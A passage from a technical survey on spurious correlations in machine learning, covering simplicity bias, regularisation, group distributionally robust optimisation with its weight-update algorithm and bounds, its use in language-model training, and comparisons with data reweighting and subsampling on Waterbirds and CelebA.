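If the norm argument is right, a model too small to memorise should do better on minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with reweighted training, which counts examples from small groups more heavily. On CelebA they trained a ResNet-10 and increased its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they passed the features of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 through a random layer of 1 to 10,000 units and trained only a linear classifier on top. They also used 3,000 synthetic examples. The table gives the worst-group test error.

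| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, models that fit all training data | Ordinary training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% at the largest sizes | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

The average error fell as the models grew, while the worst-group error of the reweighted models rose. But ordinary training did badly at every size, as the last column shows. A small model can't memorise the minority, but training that minimises the average loss lets it get the minority wrong. The experiments therefore explain why giving the minority extra weight doesn't help a large model better than they explain why ordinary training fails.

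With the synthetic data, Sagawa and colleagues could vary two properties separately. One was the share of majority examples, normally 90%. The other was how clean the spurious feature is compared with the core feature:

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each feature around its attribute, and $r$ was normally 100. Larger models did worse on the minority only when both numbers were high. With equal groups, or with the spurious feature replaced by noise, the best models were overparameterised. This is also why discarding majority examples can help. Sagawa and colleagues note that they assumed the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature in their synthetic data. In real images, the core feature may be perfectly reliable but more complicated.

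*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examines ordinary training alone, using several families of image and text networks. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Size made little difference when networks started from random weights, but larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds, where a ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet-18. Pretraining may explain this improvement, since a larger pretrained network probably starts with better features for recognising birds. These findings don't contradict the results with reweighting.

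Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) proved in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* that overparameterisation always improves minority performance in a regression model with random features. This result is less relevant to background correlations than it looks, because their setting has no background to exploit. The inputs of both groups have the same distribution, and only the relation between input and output differs.

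### Simplicity bias

In the linear model, a feature is easy to learn because its numbers are large. In a neural network, a feature can also be easy to learn because the rule that uses it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each feature's simplicity is known exactly. For a "linear" feature, one threshold separates the two classes. For a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds. One dataset has a linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each of the 50 completely determines the label.

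Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values with those from other randomly chosen examples, which breaks the feature's link with the label. Scrambling the linear feature this way reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the slab features at once had no effect, even with 249 slab features and only one linear feature. The networks could have learned the slabs, because they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent.

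Shah and colleagues found the same with pictures when they placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs.

In these tests the simple feature was perfectly reliable, so the networks lost no accuracy by ignoring the others. Shah and colleagues therefore made a version in which the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each slab feature (now with seven bands) could still give 100%. The networks again used only the linear feature and reached about 94 to 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was 98 to 100%, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions.

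Shah and colleagues also proved the effect for a network with one hidden layer, but only on a simplified dataset. They hypothesize that spurious features in real photographs are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. The bias also seems unlikely to be this extreme in photographs. On Waterbirds, an ordinary ResNet-50 does far better on the worst group than the background-only rule. Networks often encode the core feature even when their answers depend little on it.

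*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one test the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's values were 64 times as large. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models showed little of this bias. The linear result fits Bayat and colleagues' finding, since these data had no noise features that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

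Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds usually fill more of a picture than the animal does, so their size alone may make them easier for a classifier to pick up.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut also became more available as its correlation with the label grew. A 95% correlation may therefore make the background both more useful for predicting the label and faster to learn.

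LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that learning a spurious feature first can keep a network from learning the core feature, even when it cannot memorise examples. They studied a network with one hidden layer that trains on new examples at every step. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, the spurious feature, matches the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The weight on this input grows exponentially at first. The majority examples, where the spurious feature matches the label, then have large margins and produce almost no gradient, which stops the network from learning the true rule. If $\lambda$ is small enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority, even with enough data to learn the true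 rule without the spurious feature.

The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network did learn the true rule later, while some of its units kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation by LaBonte and Muthukumar gives the speed of this later learning as

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

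With 1% exceptions it is about a third of what it is with 5%.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early lead for another simplified model. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with the Adam optimiser learned more of a complex core feature and less of a simple spurious one than networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. But Shah and colleagues had found the extreme bias with several optimisers, so changing the optimiser is unlikely to solve the problem in general.

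### Regularisation and the value of a shortcut

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, asked when ordinary training picks up a spurious feature even though the label depends only on the core feature. In their model an input consists of a core part $x$, such as a boat, and a spurious part $s$, such as the blue around it. They keep the background and replace the boat with an unrelated object $\tilde{x}$, such as a truck. Then they measure how far the model's output $f$ still follows the original label $g$:

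$$\mathcal{C} = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, g\big)$$

A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal{C} = 0$. Bombari and Mondelli proved that $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average for unregularised linear regression with more examples than features, however strong the correlation. The true rule gives the background no weight, and random errors in the labels don't push its weight in any particular direction.

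Ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ for large weights, changes this. Suppose the label equals the core feature, and the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0$, the weights are 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are about 0.73 and 0.23, because two medium weights on similar features have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. If the spurious feature is four times as large, its contribution rises from 0.23 to 0.30. A very strong penalty shrinks the whole output, and $\mathcal{C}$ returns to zero.

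The effect of size in this example is a small case of Bombari and Mondelli's account of simplicity. For them, a background is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when many pictures share the same blue. They tested this account on 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks by spreading the background's variation more evenly over all directions. The more evenly they spread it, the less their models relied on the background.

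To study large models, they analysed a network with a fixed random first layer, in which only the output weights are trained. If its $p$ hidden units far outnumber the $n$ training examples, it gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

Here there are $d$ core features and $d$ spurious features, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the hidden units' response. Even with $\lambda = 0$ the effective penalty is positive, so the network learns the spurious feature where plain linear regression would not. Adding hidden units beyond this point doesn't make the problem steadily worse, because the $\tilde\mu$ term does not depend on $p$. The theorem doesn't cover networks that learn their first layer, but a two-layer network with both layers trained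 and almost no regularisation also relied on spurious features.

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits random errors in a finite training set. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and increases with the penalty. Their test data have the same correlation as the training data, so using the background can make up for some of the error in the core weights. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out pictures from the same source will therefore tend to choose a model that uses the background. This model has the lower loss as long as boats keep appearing on blue water. If objects and backgrounds vary independently, a larger $\mathcal{C}$ raises the minimum possible error.

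## How does group distributionally robust optimisation work?

Ordinary training can leave the loss on waterbirds on land high, because 56 pictures out of 4,795 hardly affect the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. Other researchers had already used this objective for data with changing label frequencies or several sources. In the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations and gave a training algorithm fast enough for neural networks. They found that large networks usually need strong regularisation for the method to work well. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but the trained classifier takes only the picture as input.

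### The objective

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the test data might follow. It looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

One common choice for $\mathcal{Q}$ is every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. If the distance is large, this includes very implausible distributions, and the model has to sacrifice accuracy to guard against them. Sagawa and colleagues used prior knowledge of the spurious attribute to choose a smaller set. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, their set contains every mixture of the $m$ groups:

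$$Q = \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g, \qquad q_g \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1$$

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. As with worst-group accuracy, the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so the objective simplifies to

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on landbirds on land, 1.2 on landbirds on water, 0.2 on waterbirds on water and 2.0 on waterbirds on land. With the group sizes of the Waterbirds training set, its average loss is 0.19, but its group DRO loss is 2.0. Halving the loss on waterbirds on land would lower the average by about 0.01 and the group DRO loss by 0.8, to 1.2, because landbirds on water would then be the worst group.

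### The algorithm

Computing every group's loss over the whole training set before each step would be too slow for a large dataset. An earlier algorithm instead picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and shifts the weights gradually. It works on the equivalent problem

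$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

by alternating between $q$ and $\theta$. Each step has four parts:

1. Choose one of the $m$ groups at random, with equal probability, and draw an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; (x,y))\big)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
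4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y))$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set how fast the weights and the model change. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches instead of single examples. The training time differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

The exponential comes from a compromise between two aims: giving more weight to groups with high losses, and staying close to the old weights. If $\ell_g$ is the current loss of group $g$, the new weights maximise

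$$\sum_g q_g\, \ell_g \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta_q} \sum_g q_g \log \frac{q_g}{q_g^{\text{old}}}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. The solution is proportional to $q_g^{\text{old}} \exp(\eta_q \ell_g)$, so every weight stays positive.

To see the size of the effect, take the four losses above, a step size $\eta_q$ of 1 and equal starting weights of 0.25, and update all four groups at once:

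| Group | Loss | Exponential of the loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| Landbird on water | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.57 |

The exponentials add up to 13.04, and each group's new weight is its exponential divided by that total. A second update with the same losses would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.80.

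The published algorithm samples one group at each step instead of updating all four at once. If it drew a waterbird on land first, that group's weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.71, and each of the others would fall to about 0.10. If it then drew a landbird on land, that group's weight would rise slightly, despite its low loss. Over many steps, each group gets about the same number of updates, so the groups with higher losses gain weight. A step size of 1 is also unrealistically large. Later applications have used 0.01 or less, and with 0.01 the simultaneous update would raise the weight of waterbirds on land only to 0.253.

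Since each update multiplies the previous weights, the effects accumulate. With equal starting weights and simultaneous updates, the weights of any two groups $g$ and $h$ satisfy

$$\log \frac{q_g}{q_h} = \eta_q \sum_{t} \big(\ell_g^{(t)} - \ell_h^{(t)}\big)$$

where the sum runs over all updates so far. The ratio stops changing when the two losses are equal. If one group's loss stays higher than all the others, however slightly, its weight eventually approaches 1. This will matter for some of the later applications.

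### What the convergence bound covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, as it is in logistic regression. Take the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-group loss. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m \sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}}$$

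where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The bound assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. It also covers the averaged parameters, while developers usually keep the parameters from a single point in training. It further assumes that each example is a fresh draw from its group's distribution. If the algorithm repeatedly draws the same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, the bound limits only the loss on the training set, and the loss on new pictures may be much higher.

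The bound isn't the best possible, even for convex losses. It implies that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduced this to $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$, which is close to the theoretical minimum. They traced the extra factor of $m$ to noise from sampling the groups uniformly. Each group comes up only once in $m$ steps on average, so its loss has to be multiplied by $m$ to compensate, which also magnifies the random variation. Their methods either draw one example from every group at each step or choose a single group in a more informed way. The improvement matters little for Waterbirds, which has four groups, but more for applications with dozens.

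*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that achieves the same order of efficiency when the number of available examples changes from step to step, for instance because human reviewers have limited time. The guarantee again requires convex losses.

Guarantees for non-convex losses are weaker. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a class of problems that includes group DRO. Its methods allow momentum and Adam-style updates, which are standard for neural networks, and need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ steps instead of the earlier $1/\varepsilon^6$. They guarantee only a point close to one where the gradient nearly vanishes, and such a point may still have a high worst-group loss. *Robust Learning of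 a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) compares the result with the best possible fit, but only for a single artificial neuron. The evidence for group DRO in deep networks therefore comes from experiments.

### Why large networks need regularisation

A network that fits every training example has a loss close to zero in every group, so it is nearly optimal for both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Changing the group weights then makes little difference, because the gradients they multiply are close to zero. The network may still have memorised the minority examples and use the background to classify everything else.

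Sagawa and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50, regularised by a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. They first set $\lambda$ to the standard 0.0001, then raised it to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset and penalty | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
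| CelebA, strong | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |

With the strong penalty, the network could no longer fit every training example, so the objective determined which errors it made. Under ERM, the errors were concentrated in the minority groups, and worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%. The strong penalty therefore helps only when combined with group DRO, which kept training accuracy high in every group. Most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Group DRO's average test accuracy was 96.6% on Waterbirds, slightly higher than ERM's with the same penalty, and 93.5% on CelebA, 2.3 points lower than ERM's.

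Stopping training early had a similar effect. After one pass through the training data, ERM had a worst-group test accuracy of 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, while group DRO had 86.0% and 88.3%.

With the standard penalty, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points on Waterbirds but brought no improvement on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues conclude from this setting that group DRO doesn't help when the network fits the training data perfectly, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds. The Waterbirds gain is too large to be explained by chance variation among the test images, because every test group has at least 642. A possible explanation is that the group weights influenced what the network learned before the losses vanished, and some of this influence lasted. Strong regularisation makes group DRO more effective, but it isn't always necessary for group DRO to help.

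Choosing the penalty strength and the length of training also requires group labels. In their final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tried several penalties and kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM, and beat simple reweighting by 3 to 6 percentage points. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds made this search easier. If it had the same skew as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and Sagawa and colleagues expect that tuning would then be harder and noisier.

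### Adjusting for group size

Regularisation doesn't reduce overfitting equally in all groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO was 15.4 points less accurate on test pictures than on training pictures in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point in the largest. The group with the highest training loss is therefore not always the one with the highest test loss. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that is larger for small groups:

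$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat{L}_g$ is the training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples, and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. The term has a square root because theoretical limits on overfitting usually do, but it only roughly estimates the gap between training and test loss.

With $C = 2$, the value that gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjusted losses of the two groups are equal only when the training loss on the smaller group is 0.23 lower, so the algorithm keeps prioritising that group for longer. In ordinary training, the same terms would only add a constant to the average loss, which would not affect the trained model.

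With $C = 4$, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The adjustment improved accuracy on the small groups but reduced it on the large ones. Landbirds on land count for 73% of the average, so a small loss there outweighs a large gain on waterbirds on land. On CelebA the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 training images, and overfitting differed less between the groups.

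### What if the groups are wrong?

A developer may not know the exact spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues tested this case on CelebA by replacing gender with a related annotation, whether the person is wearing lipstick, and adding four distractor attributes: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. These five attributes and hair colour each have two values, so they define $2^6 = 64$ groups.

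Group DRO trained on these 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The method therefore kept most of its advantage over ERM, even with 16 times as many groups to weight. Because lipstick is a good proxy for gender in celebrity photographs, the test doesn't show what happens when the annotations miss the spurious attribute entirely.

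### When a high loss does not mean poor performance

Group DRO can be combined with other losses, since the weight update requires only one number per group. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used it for distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". On Waterbirds, the student reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary distillation and 79.6% for the same small network trained directly with group DRO. However, average accuracy fell from 95.2% with ordinary distillation to 86.6%.

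The weight update treats a high loss as a sign that a group needs more training. This fails if some groups have higher losses for other reasons. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, studied speech recognition with each language as a group. The loss they used tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many of these, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages that the model recognised best. Losses also differed between languages because of sound quality and other properties that training cannot change.

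Bartelds and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training in 14 settings, combining two pretrained models with seven training sets. Group DRO increased the error rate of the worst-performing language in seven of the 14 settings and the average error rate in all of them. In one run they examined, nearly all the weight stayed on a single language for long periods, as the cumulative formula predicts when one group's loss remains the highest.

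They corrected this by dividing each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant $\alpha$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\left(\eta_q \dfrac{L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)}{\sum_{h} q_h \exp\!\left(\eta_q \dfrac{L_h}{q_h + \alpha}\right)}$$

A group that already has a large weight now gains less from the same loss. If the losses stay constant and no weight reaches zero, the weights settle where $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$, instead of concentrating on one group. Bartelds and colleagues also computed each loss on batches with about the same total length of audio. Their version had a lower worst-language error rate than both ordinary training and group DRO in every setting. The largest relative reduction was 47.1%, from 97.2% with ordinary training to 51.4%.

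Zhang and colleagues propose another remedy for groups with unusually high losses. They minimise the average loss of the $k$ worst groups instead of the loss of the single worst group. With $k = 1$ this is group DRO. A larger $k$ limits the influence of one group whose loss training cannot reduce, but it also gives less protection to a high-loss group that could still improve.

### Training language models

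Developers of language models have used group DRO mainly to decide how much to train on each kind of text or task. Their groups are usually subjects, tasks or levels of difficulty rather than combinations of a label and a spurious attribute. Better results therefore show that the weighting is useful without showing that the model has stopped using shortcuts.

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes an influential early method, DoReMi (2023), which sets the proportions of different sources in the training text. DoReMi compares the loss on each source with that of a reference model and gives more weight to the sources where the difference is largest, which avoids favouring text that is hard for any model. But large language models typically process each training text only once, so the loss estimates are noisy and the weights can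 swing widely. Reaching a stable mixture may then require a large fraction of the training text.

Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, replaced the level of the loss with its rate of improvement. For target task $n$ at step $t$, this is

$$r_n^{(t)} = \frac{l_n(\theta_t) - l_n(\theta_{t+1})}{l_n(\theta_t)}$$

The method gives more weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly, and trains more on the sources of text that help with those tasks. It needs no reference model. In experiments with models of up to 0.7 billion parameters, it outperformed the baselines on six reasoning benchmarks and in modelling eight languages with little training text. These models are very small by current standards, and the convergence proof assumes strongly convex losses, which language models don't have.

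Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applied group DRO to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how often the model had recently solved them, so the groups needed no annotation and changed during training. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for one with 8 billion. A second version, which varied the number of attempts per problem instead of the group weights, improved results by about as much.

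Panaganti and colleagues used the best checkpoint from each run and measured overall accuracy rather than accuracy on the hardest group. Early in training, the extra weight went largely to problems the model could already solve sometimes, not to those it never solved. The method seems to have worked mainly by choosing problems of a suitable difficulty.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, examined how noise affects the weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate three teachers, which specialised in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Plain group DRO, with one group per subject, did better than a fixed mixture on all six benchmarks, but on four of them it did worse than two existing methods that track progress in each subject.

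In a run with plain group DRO, the subject with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. In more than half of the steps without sudden spikes, the two highest losses differed by less than one standard deviation of the noise, so many of these changes were probably due to noise. A burst in the programming loss, to about 30 times its usual level, raised the weight of programming from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until the end of training, although programming was no longer the worst subject. In the cumulative formula, an extreme loss adds a term that never fades, so only later differences in the opposite direction can cancel it.

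Chen and colleagues changed the method so that differences within the noise have little effect and a single extreme value can't dominate. They also compared each subject's loss with its own lowest level so far, which directs the extra training to subjects that are getting worse. Their version ranked first on five of the six benchmarks. It scored 26.7% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 23.9% for plain group DRO and 23.3% for the fixed mixture.

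These three changes may not account for the whole improvement over plain group DRO. When a subject's weight rises, the new version trains on more prompts from that subject, while plain group DRO multiplies the loss on the same number of prompts, which also amplifies the noise. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the scores by at most 1.3 points, with each removal tested in a single run.

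## Does simply balancing the data work as well?

Balancing the data mostly works as well on Waterbirds and CelebA. Developers who give every group the same weight in training, or discard images until the groups are equally large, get a worst-group accuracy close to that of group DRO. They need the same group labels as group DRO, but they can use an ordinary training algorithm. How the methods compare depends a good deal on tuning, and published results for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by more than 25 points.

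### Four ways to balance a dataset

Idrissi and colleagues tested four baselines. Reweighting gives rare examples more weight, and subsampling discards some common ones. Either method can balance the classes (waterbirds and landbirds) or the groups.

| Baseline | Effect on the Waterbirds training set |
|---|---|
| Class reweighting | A waterbird counts 3.3 times as much as a landbird |
| Class subsampling | 1,113 images per class remain, 2,226 of 4,795 in total |
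| Group reweighting | A waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land |
| Group subsampling | 56 images per group remain, 224 of 4,795 in total |

The factor of 62 is the ratio of the group sizes, 3,498 to 56. Idrissi and colleagues reweighted by changing how often each image is sampled, so that a batch contains equally many images from every group on average. With 4,795 draws per epoch, each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 21 times per epoch, and each image of a landbird on land about once every three epochs. Multiplying the losses by the same factors has the same effect on average.

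Class balancing needs no group labels, but it doesn't remove the correlation between class and background. After class subsampling, about 95% of the remaining landbirds are on land, and the background-only rule is still right 95% of the time. Group balancing removes the correlation, because each background then has as many waterbirds as landbirds.

### When can fixed weights match group DRO?

Group reweighting minimises the plain average of the $m$ group losses:

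$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} L_g(\theta)$$

With the losses from the earlier group DRO example (0.1, 1.2, 0.2 and 2.0), this average is 0.875, while the group DRO objective is 2.0. A model can lower the average by improving on any group, even one where it already does well. However, fixed weights other than equal ones might lead to the group DRO solution.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the losses are convex, the group DRO solution $\theta^*$ also minimises the weighted loss $\sum_g q^*_g L_g(\theta)$ for some weights $q^*$. But $q^*$ depends on $\theta^*$, so finding the weights is no easier than solving the group DRO problem.

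For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter, in which the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, but every weighting leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0. Simple numbers show how this can happen. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, solution B has the reverse, and the compromise has 0.6 on both. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted losses are

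$$A: \; 1-w, \qquad B: \; w, \qquad \text{compromise}: \; 0.6$$

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so A or B always beats the compromise. This cannot happen with convex losses, because the point halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both data points.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, examined how much this matters for neural networks. They proved that every local minimum of the group DRO objective is a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of some weighted average loss. In cases like the counterexample, that point can be a maximum of the weighted loss. They consider this unlikely in large networks, whose loss surfaces are nearly flat in most directions. They also show that the usual group DRO algorithms, which adjust weights gradually, would fail to find such a solution anyway. They conclude that these algorithms do not differ substantially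 in practice from well-chosen fixed weights. Inverse group size isn't necessarily a good choice of weights, however.

### Why do weights lose their effect?

Like group DRO, fixed weights have little effect once a network fits every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs their effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Among networks that differed only in their random starting point, the figure was 78%. (Each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine runs, which makes agreement easier.)

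The mathematics is clearest for a linear classifier with logistic loss. Let $\mu$ be the margin of a training example, meaning the output times the label. Once $\mu$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-\mu}$, and a weight of 62 changes it to

$$62\,e^{-\mu} = e^{-(\mu - \log 62)} \approx e^{-(\mu - 4.1)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.1. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent increases all the margins without limit, so a difference of 4.1 eventually becomes negligible. The classifier approaches the smallest-norm solution described earlier, also called the maximum-margin solution, which depends only on the positions of the examples closest to the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that the weights still affect how fast the classifier approaches that solution.

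Zhai, Dan and colleagues extended the argument to weights that change during training, as in group DRO, in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). With squared loss, each gradient step on a linear model adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits every label exactly, so training ends at the same parameters whatever the weights, though it may take a different path. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks, whose training resembles that of a linear model.

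They also showed why a weak penalty on large parameters doesn't help. If the penalised network still gets its training error below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The penalty has to be strong enough to make the network fit the training data noticeably worse, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO experiments. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty preserved some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, another form of regularisation, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same.

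These theorems assume very long training and, for networks, extreme width, so they don't show what happens in a ResNet-50. Byrd and Lipton found that weights still had some effect on a residual network after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside the network. This may be why group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even at 100% training accuracy, although the same kind of network showed no such gain on CelebA.

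Subsampling doesn't have this problem, because it changes which examples the classifier has to fit. In the linear model of core, spurious and noise features, subsampling makes the spurious feature useless for predicting the label. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that larger models had a lower worst-group error with subsampling, but not with reweighting. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small reweighted model. Their average errors were about the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

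### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

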